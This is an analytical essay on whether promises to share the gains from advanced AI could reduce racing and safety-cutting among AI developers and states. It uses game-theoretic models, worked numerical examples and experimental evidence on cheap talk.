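# Whether promises to share the gains from AI can slow the race to build it

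## What a pledge to share AI gains is and how it might slow a race

In a gain-sharing pledge, a company or state promises others part of its gains from advanced AI before anyone knows who will develop the technology first. Some pledgers want to be fair or to win public goodwill. A pledge can also be strategic, because a rival that expects a share even if it loses has less reason to hurry and may take more care over safety.

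Suppose two developers, A and B, are close to a breakthrough worth 100 to whichever gets there first. A promises to give B a fifth of the gains if A wins. Before the promise, B expected 100 from winning and nothing from losing, so its stake in the race, the difference between the two, was 100. If B believes the promise, it now expects 20 from losing, and its stake falls to 80. Had A promised the same fifth to a charity, B's stake would have stayed at 100, unless B cared about the charity. The effect therefore depends on who receives the share as well as on its size.

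### Why each side cuts safety

Racing means spending more, or taking less care over safety, to reach advanced AI before a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race starts when each company values first place above second. If one company cuts its spending on safety to go faster, it improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. This can continue until the winner's system is barely worth having.

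Some invented figures make the trap easier to see. Say that a careful developer's system never fails, while a careless developer's system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the gains for both. If A and B take equal care, each wins half the time. If only one of them cuts safety, that one wins nine times in ten. B can then expect the following:

| | No pledge | A pledges a fifth to B | A pledges two fifths to B |
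|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Only B cuts safety | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Only A cuts safety | 10 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| Both cut safety | 35 | 42 | 49 |

Without a pledge, B does better by cutting safety whatever A does. B can expect 63 rather than 50 if A is careful, and 35 rather than 10 if A is not. A is in the same position, so both cut safety and each expects 35, when both could have had 50. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, as it is in this game, which is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

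The same pressure pushes labs to move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hope to gain. In a race of three, each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, but keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of winning the commercial prize. With Gan's illustrative inputs, which include a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months.

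In this model, one lab slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule for all three. When one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two still put 35 percent of their computing power into research, down from 50 percent, and the world gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan argues that each lab still gains as much from speeding up. A gain-sharing pledge is meant to reduce that gain directly by making it less valuable to win the race. It would do little about the other cause of racing in the model, which is that each lab neglects the danger it creates for the rest.

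The real race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, in which case speed is worth less than the racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, a lead so great that no one could punish its holder for breaking a promise, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. For Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, the contest between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears that the other will not. That fear may be enough to keep a race going. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival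 seemed unacceptable. But if fear is the main cause of the race, a pledger may slow it more by reassuring its rival than by paying it.

### Two ways a pledge could work

A pledge can reduce how much a rival gains by winning rather than losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reason that as this gap shrinks, firms are in effect competing for a smaller part of the market, and so put more into safety. In the table, when A is careful, B gains 13 by cutting safety if A has made no promise and 5 if A has promised a fifth, so B still cuts. If A promises two fifths, B expects 70 from being careful and 67 from cutting safety, so it is careful. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, argue similarly that if the promise is credible, a state may gain more by reducing its own investment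 in AI and enjoying the shared benefits than by entering a risky race.

Even with a pledge of two fifths, B prefers to be careful only if A is careful too. If A cuts safety, B still does better by cutting it as well (49 against 35.2). The pledge also gives A no new reason to be careful. A receives nothing if B wins, so the pledge reduces A's expected payoff by two fifths in every row of the table and leaves the ranking of A's options unchanged. B can work this out. With these figures, B should be careful only if it thinks the chance that A will be careful is above about 82 percent, and being certain that A will pay doesn't make B that confident. A matching promise from B would help, because A would then expect 50 from being careful alongside a careful B and only 41.8 from cutting safety. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed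 it.

A pledge can also change what the rival believes about the pledger. B cannot observe whether A sincerely intends to share or is a pretender who means to keep everything. Game theorists call this kind of hidden characteristic a player's type. If a pretender would not have made the pledge, then the pledge is evidence that A is sincere, and B may become more confident that A will also keep its word about safety. Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, the probability that each company assigns to the other's cooperation, from incentives, the payoffs in each case. They add that better payoffs from cooperating make cooperation more likely, and that a company has more reason to cooperate when it expects the other to do so.

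Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose A signs an enforceable contract that is easy to sign. B can count on a fifth of A's profits, so it has less to gain from winning. But an insincere company could have signed just as easily, so B knows no more than before about whether A will test its system properly. Now suppose A convinces B that it is sincere by making a large sacrifice that no insincere company would make, but it offers a share of only one percent, or offers the share to people B doesn't care about. B thinks better of A but still has nearly as much to gain from beating it. The same is true if B fears military domination, because a fifth of A's profits would be poor compensation for that. A's sincerity may also last only as long as its present management.

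Most of the formal work so far is about the stake a pledge creates. Bova and colleagues, for instance, leave out the case where each firm knows only its own capabilities, because a pledge would then also act as a signal, making the analysis harder.

A promise lowers the stake only if it is credible, meaning that the rival believes it because the pledger will have reason to keep it when it falls due. Good intentions at the time of signing are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) gives the standard example. A state that leads in AI offers regular payments to a laggard in return for staying out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no further need to keep paying. Even a leader that made the offer sincerely would then stop if it followed its own interest. The laggard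 foresees this from the start and refuses the deal.

A commitment gives a firm a reason to keep its promise by making the promise damaging or impossible to break. Bova and colleagues raise two doubts about commitments among firms. The larger is whether the winner will honour the commitment, since a firm with enormous profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The other is whether firms will want to withdraw once they learn how capable each of them is. Their results on this second doubt are encouraging, since firms in the model rarely want to withdraw.

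### What the pledger shares, and who receives it

Money is the simplest thing to share. Dennis and colleagues also list access to advanced systems, for example through an online interface, and the resources for building them, such as computing power, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods. A pledger can also offer a say in decisions, such as a vote on when to deploy a new system.

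Benefit sharing, which includes most transfers of money, leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, while power sharing shifts it towards the recipient, as a transfer of key technology or a real vote would. The two can overlap, because a large enough payment that the pledger cannot take back also gives the recipient power. Power sharing is likely to matter more to a rival that fears for its security, but it is also riskier. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing particular technologies could narrow the gap between a leading and a lagging state, and so draw the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

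The modern version of the pledge was first meant to benefit the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits, mainly out of concern about lost jobs and inequality. Racing comes up only in passing, in a shorter paper with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which remarks that spreading the money internationally could reduce adversarial competition between countries. The 2020 report does claim that a firm that signs would send "a convincing, costly signal" that it means to develop AI ethically. This is hard to reconcile with the report's legal argument that directors may sign because the clause's expected cost is so low, since a firm that was only pretending could afford to sign too.

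A year later, Bova and colleagues built the clause into a model of a race. In their model, a pledge to the public slows a rival only to the extent that the rival values the causes that receive the money. If firms regard the donations as no better than a disaster, the pledge shrinks the winner's and the losers' payoffs in the same proportion, and no firm changes its level of safety.

A promise to the rival is more direct. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Stafford and Trager propose a similar exchange between states, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced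 nuclear weapons.

Much of the work from 2024 and 2025 concerns a third group, the states outside the race. In 2024 O'Keefe proposed an alliance of countries that would commit to safe development and keep high-risk systems from non-members, with shared benefits as part of the deal. Dennis and colleagues then set out the options for sharing benefits and the motives for doing so, which include economic development, technological independence and easing competition. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the billions of people, many in poorer countries, whom AI development may leave out.

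Pledges to outside states may dissuade them from starting risky programmes of their own. But such pledges seem unlikely to lower the main rival's stake in the race, and could raise it. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States might share benefits to build a coalition that denies AI resources to its adversaries. China would have little reason to find such a pledge reassuring. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published by Tech Policy Press, predicts that, given this rivalry, benefit sharing will tend to reinforce the existing concentration of power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list how to make benefit sharing between rivals credible as an open research question.

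### Questions for judging a pledge

Someone who has to judge a particular pledge can save effort by taking the questions in order.

1. Would the pledge matter if the rival believed every word of it? If the share is too small, or goes to someone the rival does not care about, better enforcement will not make it slow the race.
2. Do the words alone carry any information? A pretender can usually make the same announcement as a sincere sharer.
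3. Does making the pledge cost a pretender more than it costs a sincere sharer? If so, the rival can learn from it even when the words alone reveal nothing. If not, the pledge can still lower the rival's stake, but only through the next two conditions.
4. Does it bind after victory? The pledger's reasons to keep its word today, such as its reputation and its need for partners, may be gone by the time the payment is due.
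5. Can anyone check it? The recipient has to know how large the gains were and whether its share arrived, and a pledger that asked for restraint in return has to know whether the rival really slowed down.

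## Calculating how far a believed pledge would slow a rival

Models of races can be used to estimate how far a rival would slow down if it fully believed a pledge. Their inputs are invented, because nobody has measured what a real AI developer would gain by winning rather than losing, but working through the models shows what the effect depends on.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model on which much later work on AI races builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI, if it comes first, works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team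 with the highest score wins.

A team gets 1 if it wins without causing a disaster, and 1 − e if another team does so, where e is its enmity towards the winner. If the winner causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the size of its lead limits how much care it can take. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the laggard could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. The laggard would then expect nearly 0.4 from winning, against 0.3 (half of 0.6) from letting the leader win, so it would overtake. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, where the laggard expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses and so gains nothing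 by overtaking.

The winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here, a lead of 0.2 divided by an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. A longer lead or lower enmity would make the winner safer, and a gain-sharing pledge would work by lowering enmity. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss pledges, but their suggestions for lowering enmity include sharing technologies or discoveries and merging into joint projects.

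This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. In an example with two teams, each team's capability could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is again 0.5. According to the model's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 19 percent if each knows only its own, and 23 percent if both know both. In the last case, a leader cuts safety whenever it sees a rival close behind.

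That result may not count against openness between real rivals, because each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and can't change it later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. If the firms can hide their latest systems for a while, each can build a longer lead before the other responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Real developers also respond to each other over months and years, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether disclosure would help a pledge.

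### What happens when every firm pledges

Bova and colleagues add a Windfall Clause to the 2013 model, under which every firm commits to donate the same share of the prize if it wins. A firm may value the donation less than money it keeps, and a second kind of enmity measures the difference. A donation enmity of 0 means the firm values the donation as much as its own profits, and 1 means it regards the donation as no better than a disaster.

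If the pledged share is t and the donation enmity is d, a safe win is worth 1 − td to the winner instead of 1. The pledge also makes a safe loss worth more to the laggard, as long as the laggard would rather the money went to the chosen causes than to its rival. The firms then behave as if enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

Suppose that donations count as 20 percent as bad as a disaster and that every firm pledges half the prize. With the lead of 0.2 from before, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.278, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Other pledges give these results:

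| Share pledged by every firm | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65 percent | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A pledge of about 65 percent lowers effective enmity to 0.2, the same size as the lead, and the winner can adopt full safety. Its payoff more than doubles even though it gives away almost two-thirds of the prize, because a certain payoff of 0.87 is better than a 40 percent chance of 1. A larger pledge makes the race no safer and lowers the winner's payoff, so the leader does best with the smallest pledge that produces full safety.

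These results depend on the firms thinking reasonably well of the causes. If donation enmity were 0.71, full safety would require a pledge of 84 percent, and the leader would end up with 0.4, the same as it expects without a pledge. If enmity were any higher, no clause would leave the leader better off.

### Closer races, more firms and the time of signing

If the lead is only 0.05, the winner's safety is 0.1 without a pledge, and a pledge of half the prize raises it only to 0.18. Full safety requires a pledge of about 92 percent of the prize. The leader still gains more from that large pledge than it did from the smaller one in the easier race, because its payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.82. Bova and colleagues find throughout the model that firms have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous.

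More competitors have the same effect. If two firms must decide whether to sign before they know their capabilities, with capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.5, they will pledge the whole prize if donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45 percent risk of disaster without a clause, up from 23 percent with two, and the firms will sign at a donation enmity of up to 0.67. That is higher than their enmity towards each other, so they would sign even though they would rather a competitor kept the money than the causes got it.

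A newer model supports the premise that crowded races are worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Firms in that position should welcome a way out. But a clause that takes effect only when everyone has signed is harder to bring into force when more firms must sign, and a promise to share gains with the losers gives each of them less when there are more of them. For example, a fifth of the gains divided among four rivals gives each a twentieth.

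Firms can also sign a clause before anyone knows who is ahead, or after everyone does. If they wait, they can fit the promised share to the actual lead, like the 65 percent in the example. Firms that sign early have to promise all the gains to guarantee full safety, because the race might turn out to be very close. Bova and colleagues still advise against waiting, since persuading every competitor takes time and safety research may need to grow soon.

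Firms that sign early might regret it once they learn where they stand in the race. In the example, a leader bound to give away everything gets 0.8. It would rather renegotiate down to 65 percent and get 0.87. But it would get 0.4 with no clause, so it still prefers the strict clause to none. This is why firms in the model rarely want to withdraw, and why Bova and colleagues call an early clause a credible commitment.

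The conclusion does not hold for a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity. Such a leader is fully safe without any clause, so a pledge only costs it money and it would prefer to leave. This describes 56 percent of races in the two-firm case with capabilities between 0 and 2. If the leader left, the intended recipients would lose their donations, but the loss of safety would be small. With everything pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, only leaders whose safety without the clause would be above 0.8 prefer to leave. The conclusion therefore holds for the dangerous races, in which the clause does the most good.

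### The winner's temptation to keep everything

A firm that stays in the clause until the end of the race may still refuse to pay. During the race, the leader stays in because its payoff is 0.87 with the clause and 0.4 without it. Once it has won safely, it no longer needs the clause to reduce the danger. It then gets 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything, so it will not pay if it follows its own interest and nothing else binds it.

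The extra 0.13 the leader would gain by refusing to pay is small compared with what the clause achieved, but the prospect of refusal can undo all of that. A laggard that foresees the refusal gives the pledge no weight. Effective enmity then returns to 0.5 and safety to 0.4, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 instead of 0.87. The leader would therefore be better off if something forced it to pay.

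The less the winner values the recipients, the more it gains by reneging. The gain equals the pledged share multiplied by donation enmity, here 0.65 times 0.2, or 0.13. If donation enmity were 0.5, full safety would require a pledge of 75 percent, and the winner would gain 0.375 by reneging. A designer can reduce the temptation to renege by choosing causes that the signatories value.

Bova and colleagues answer that firms gain so much from a working clause that they have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. That explains why firms would look for something to bind the winner, but not what would bind it. The simulated race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes developers who promise to be safe and then are not. Voluntary promises improve the results there because other developers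 or an institution can punish those who break them. However, the punishment is to slow them down, which would hardly matter to a developer that had already won.

### Paying the rival or paying outsiders

In the 2013 model, going faster raises the chance of disaster. Racing can also mean spending more, and economists often study that kind of race with a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. In the usual form, given in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a player's expected payoff is the value it puts on the prize multiplied by its chance of winning, minus the cost of its own effort.

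Let A and B compete for a prize of 100. If A's stake is a and B's is b, then in equilibrium A spends a²b/(a + b)² and B spends ab²/(a + b)². When the stakes are equal, each side spends a quarter of its stake. A pledge of 20 then has the following effects, with payoffs counted after spending:

| | A spends | B spends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
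| A pledges 20 to B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A pledges 20 to outsiders | 19.8 | 24.7 | 15.8 | 30.9 |
| A and B each pledge 20 to outsiders | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A and B each pledge 20 to the other | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |

When A makes its promise to B, both stakes fall to 80, because B gets 20 even if it loses and A keeps only 80 if it wins. B's spending then falls from 25 to 20. When A makes the same promise to outsiders whom neither side values, B's stake stays at 100. B's spending still falls slightly, to 24.7, but only because A has less to win and is therefore a slightly weaker opponent.

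The pledge to B lowers A's payoff from 25 to 20 and raises B's to 40, so A would need some other reason to make it. The pledge also reduces total spending on the race by 10. A is no worse off if it values that reduction at 5 or more, for example because a slower race is less likely to end in disaster.

Mutual pledges leave both sides better off, at 35 each, but neither side has a reason to go first. A gets 5 more by not pledging, whether B has pledged (40 rather than 35) or not (25 rather than 20). Pledging is thus a prisoner's dilemma of its own, which the two sides can escape by making each promise conditional on the other. Larger mutual pledges leave both even better off, and when each side pledges 50, they split the prize equally and neither has any reason to spend. This outcome is ideal in the model only because someone always wins the prize, however little the two sides spend.

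A one-sided pledge can leave the leader no worse off once the danger of a disaster is included in the calculation. In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If it alone promises half the prize directly to the laggard, the laggard's effective enmity halves to 0.25, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader then has a 0.8 probability of keeping half the prize, so it still expects 0.4, even if it places no value on what the laggard receives.

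The two models also give different results for donations that nobody in the race values. In the version by Bova and colleagues, such donations leave safety unchanged. In the contest, two such pledges cut each side's spending from 25 to 20, because they shrink the prize without making racing cheaper. Promises to outsiders might therefore make competitors spend less without making them more careful.

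The advantage of paying the rival rather than outsiders also assumes that luck plays some part. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) explains that the contest above belongs to a family whose other extreme is the all-pay auction, in which whoever spends most is certain to win. In that auction, each side would spend 50 on average without a pledge. If A promised 20 to B, both would spend 40 on average. If A promised the 20 to outsiders, B would still average 40, since A would never bid more than 80 and B would have no need to go higher. The recipient still matters when both sides pledge, because they spend 30 each if they pledge to each other and 40 each if they pledge to outsiders. When only one side pledges, choosing the rival over outsiders makes the most difference where a competitor that spends less still has a fair chance of winning.

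### How doubt weakens the effect

The rival's stake falls only as far as it believes the promise. In the contest, A's pledge of 20 leaves B with a stake of 100 minus 20 times the probability that A will pay. If B is certain, its stake is 80 and it spends 20. If B thinks the chances are even, its expected stake is 90 and it spends 22.4. At a one-in-four chance, the figures are 95 and 23.7, so three-quarters of the effect has gone. (The spending figures allow for B's not knowing whether it faces a sincere sharer with a stake of 80 or a pretender with a stake of 100.)

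Doubt hurts a sincere pledger because it still has to pay the full 20 if it wins, but faces an opponent that spends more. If B thinks A is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, a sincere A expects 17.7, down from 20 when B trusts it completely, while B expects 32.4. A pretender making the same pledge expects 27.7, more than the 25 it would get without a pledge. The pretender would expect 30.6 if B trusted it completely. In this contest, an insincere pledge is therefore worth more when the rival is readier to believe it.

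### Estimates for several labs and for states

Gan's model of three racing labs gives some idea of what sharing might do on a larger scale. Each lab has some value that it would lose only in a catastrophe, plus a chance at a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by 2.5. The prize is half of the labs' total value.

Gan works out what happens if the prize makes up only a quarter of the total, but does not consider pledges. Three labs could bring that about by promising to split half of the prize equally, whoever wins it. The promise nearly halves how much danger a month's delay must remove for a lab to accept it. Labs then put 8.4 percent of their computing power into making their systems more capable, instead of 50 percent. The race takes 29 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

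If the labs split the whole prize equally, the risk would fall to 12 percent. Under a common rule on speed, which also accounts for the danger each lab creates for the others, it would fall to 6 percent. If the labs gave half the prize to outsiders whom none of them valued, the half they kept would still make up a third of what they had left. They would also slow down, but the model's results imply that they would put more than 11 percent of their computing power into research and that the risk would stay above 53 percent.

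These effects are so large partly because of the starting assumptions. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, only a very attractive prize could make them spend that much. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, splitting the whole prize reduces the risk of catastrophe to about 10 percent, and a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. Sharing still closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the rule, down from 91 percent when the chance at full speed is 75 percent.

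*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states choosing between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, with a 15 percent risk of losing control if the winner raced. Its formulas show how a better result for the loser would affect two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If the loser gets nothing, each state will keep to a mutual pause only if it considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, 0.8 times is enough. A pledge would lower the threshold further, because the loser's share would come out of the winner's gains.

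But over most of this range, a race can also continue because neither state will pause alone. A state will pause while its rival races only if it considers losing control at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good, or 5.9 times if the loser gets its 30 percent. Between the lower and the higher threshold, each state's best choice is to match what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find an intermediate level of danger at which both racing and restraint are equilibria. A pledge can move competitors into this middle range, where restraint becomes possible, but they will still race if each expects the other to.

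### Why enormous gains could make sharing cheap

In the calculations with money so far, the second half of the prize is worth as much as the first. If each extra dollar matters less to a competitor as it grows richer, promising it a small share can slow it much more. The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that if AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold, taking everything would be worth little more than taking a reasonable share. Trying to take everything would also provoke conflict, so on balance it would be a bad bet.

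A common way to represent this is to measure well-being by the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Let each side start with wealth of 1 and compete for a prize of 1,000. The winner's well-being rises from 0 to 6.9. A loser that gets nothing stays at 0, so its stake is also 6.9. If one side pledges part of the prize, the results are:

| Share promised to the rival | Rival's stake | Cost to the pledger if it wins |
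|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 percent | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 50 percent | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A promise of one-tenth removes two-thirds of the rival's stake and leaves the winner almost as well off, so the winner's temptation to renege is small, at 0.1. In the 2013 model, if a disaster left everyone with the wealth they have now, the promise would reduce the laggard's enmity from 1 to 0.33, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6.

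The argument works only if the gains are this large. If the prize were only half of each side's present wealth, a pledge of one-tenth of it would reduce the rival's stake from 0.41 to 0.36, only slightly more than the 10% reduction it would produce if every dollar counted the same. A rival that expects AI to be an ordinary profitable product has little reason to settle for a small share, so both the pledger and the rival must expect enormous gains while they are still deciding how fast to go.

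Logarithms are also a crude guide to how people value great fortunes. A later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, although a logarithm treats the two as equal. This strengthens the case for sharing, because it shrinks the difference in value between a large share and an even larger one. A more serious problem is that the reasoning fits people better than companies. A person can have enough to live on, but a company whose managers are there to maximise profits may value the last billion as much as the first, which makes the earlier calculations more realistic for such a company.

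### Prizes that money cannot divide

Every estimate of this kind assumes that the winner can hand over part of what the rival wants. Bova and colleagues explicitly assume that the prize is divisible and that one part of it is as good as another. Suppose instead that, of a prize worth 100, 60 is the status of being first, which A can't share, and only 40 is money. If A promises B a fifth of the money, B receives 8, its stake falls to 92, and both sides spend 23, compared with 20 when A could promise a fifth of the whole prize. Even if A promised all of the money, B's stake would still be 60.

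Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development may be a race without a finish line, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead rather than to win a single prize. A share of one year's profits would then do little for a company that expected to fall further behind every year after. To lower that company's stake in winning, the pledge would have to keep paying for as long as the leader's advantage lasted.

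Concern about status also weakens the argument from enormous gains. A rival that receives a tenth of the thousandfold prize becomes about a hundred times richer, but the winner is still about nine times richer than the rival. The pledge gives a rival nearly everything it could want if it cares mainly about its own wealth, but leaves it far behind if it cares about its wealth relative to the winner's. The later *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* essay suggests that great absolute wealth would somewhat reduce concern about status, but counts the desire for power over others as a remaining problem.

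A state that expects the winner to control it is even harder to buy off, because it cannot count on keeping the money it receives. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A government with that preference would keep racing unless the pledge gave it some protection against the winner.

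## Judging whether a bare promise tells a rival anything

Economists call a company's promise to share the gains from AI cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A rival slows down only as far as it believes the promise, so the promise's value depends on what the rival can learn from it. In theory the rival can often learn nothing, but people in experiments keep their word more often than the theory predicts.

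### When costless words can inform

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the principle with an employer who must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she would want the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

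In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cases where the two sides' interests partly agree. The sender then reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

For example, suppose a company knows what share of its gains it will give away, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It wants its rival to expect exactly 10 percentage points more than the truth, because a larger exaggeration could cause a backlash later. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it, but it can trust a statement that the share will be below or above 30 percent. If the rival hears "below", it expects 15 percent, and if it hears "above", it expects 65. A company that means to give 20 percent would like the rival to expect 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65, so the company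 tells the truth. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even this vague statement would carry no information.

In a race, the pledger usually wants its rival to expect as large a share of the gains as possible. In the earlier contest between A and B, a pretender gained from being believed just as a sincere sharer did, so both would promise to share. Game theorists call this pooling. Because both types make the same promise, B learns nothing from it about which type it faces.

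### Aumann's objection to promises of restraint

A competitor can also promise to hold back in the race. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a promise about the speaker's own conduct. Such a promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. If a friend wants company and says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests.

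The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can be self-committing and still prove nothing. His payoffs can be read as a race, with A's payoff first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If each side expects the other to hold back, both hold back and get 9 each. If each expects the other to race, both race and get 7 each. Because holding back against a racer yields 0, a side should hold back only if it is more than 87.5 percent sure that the other will.

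Suppose A promises to hold back. If B believes it, A gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But even if A plans to race, it wants B to believe the promise, because racing gets A 8 if B holds back and only 7 if B races. Since A would make the promise whatever it intended, Aumann concluded that an agreement to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do".

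The economist Joseph Farrell had replied to this argument in 1988 that it depends on timing. The objection is compelling if A decides what to do before speaking. It is less clear if A speaks first, because an A that expects B to believe its promise then does best by keeping it. A developer that promises restraint after ordering the chips for a much larger model has already decided, while one that promises before setting its budget has not. Farrell and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of the objection but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

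In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint fails both tests. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, so A would break its promise even if B believed it. The first example of a race, before any pledge, was a prisoner's dilemma.

Credible pledges of money can turn that dilemma into a game like Aumann's. If each company can count on two-fifths of the other's gains, it does best to be careful if its rival is careful, as shown earlier, but to cut safety if its rival does (35 against 31.2). Aumann's objection still applies, because a company that means to cut safety still prefers a careful rival. But each company now needs to be only about 32 percent sure that the other will be careful for care to be its better choice, so a promise that the rival only half believes could be enough.

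A promise to share money is harder to believe than a promise to be careful, because the winner is tempted to keep everything regardless of what the loser believed.

### Experiments on promises of restraint

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection with 252 students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in pairs that changed each time. In most sessions, one member of each pair first marked on a slip of paper which action he or she intended to take. The payoffs in one version were exactly ten times Aumann's, and two other versions made it less costly to trust someone who then raced. The three versions gave similar results, which the first row of this table combines:

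| Game | Senders who promised restraint | Promises kept | Pairs in which both held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's type, promise before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Aumann's type, choice before promise | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Aumann's type, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The results support Farrell on timing. When senders spoke before choosing, nearly all kept their promises and their partners trusted them. When senders had to choose before speaking, groups varied widely, and on the strictest statistical test the outcomes did not differ from those without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised restraint and then broke the promise, so the students were not simply reluctant to lie in writing.

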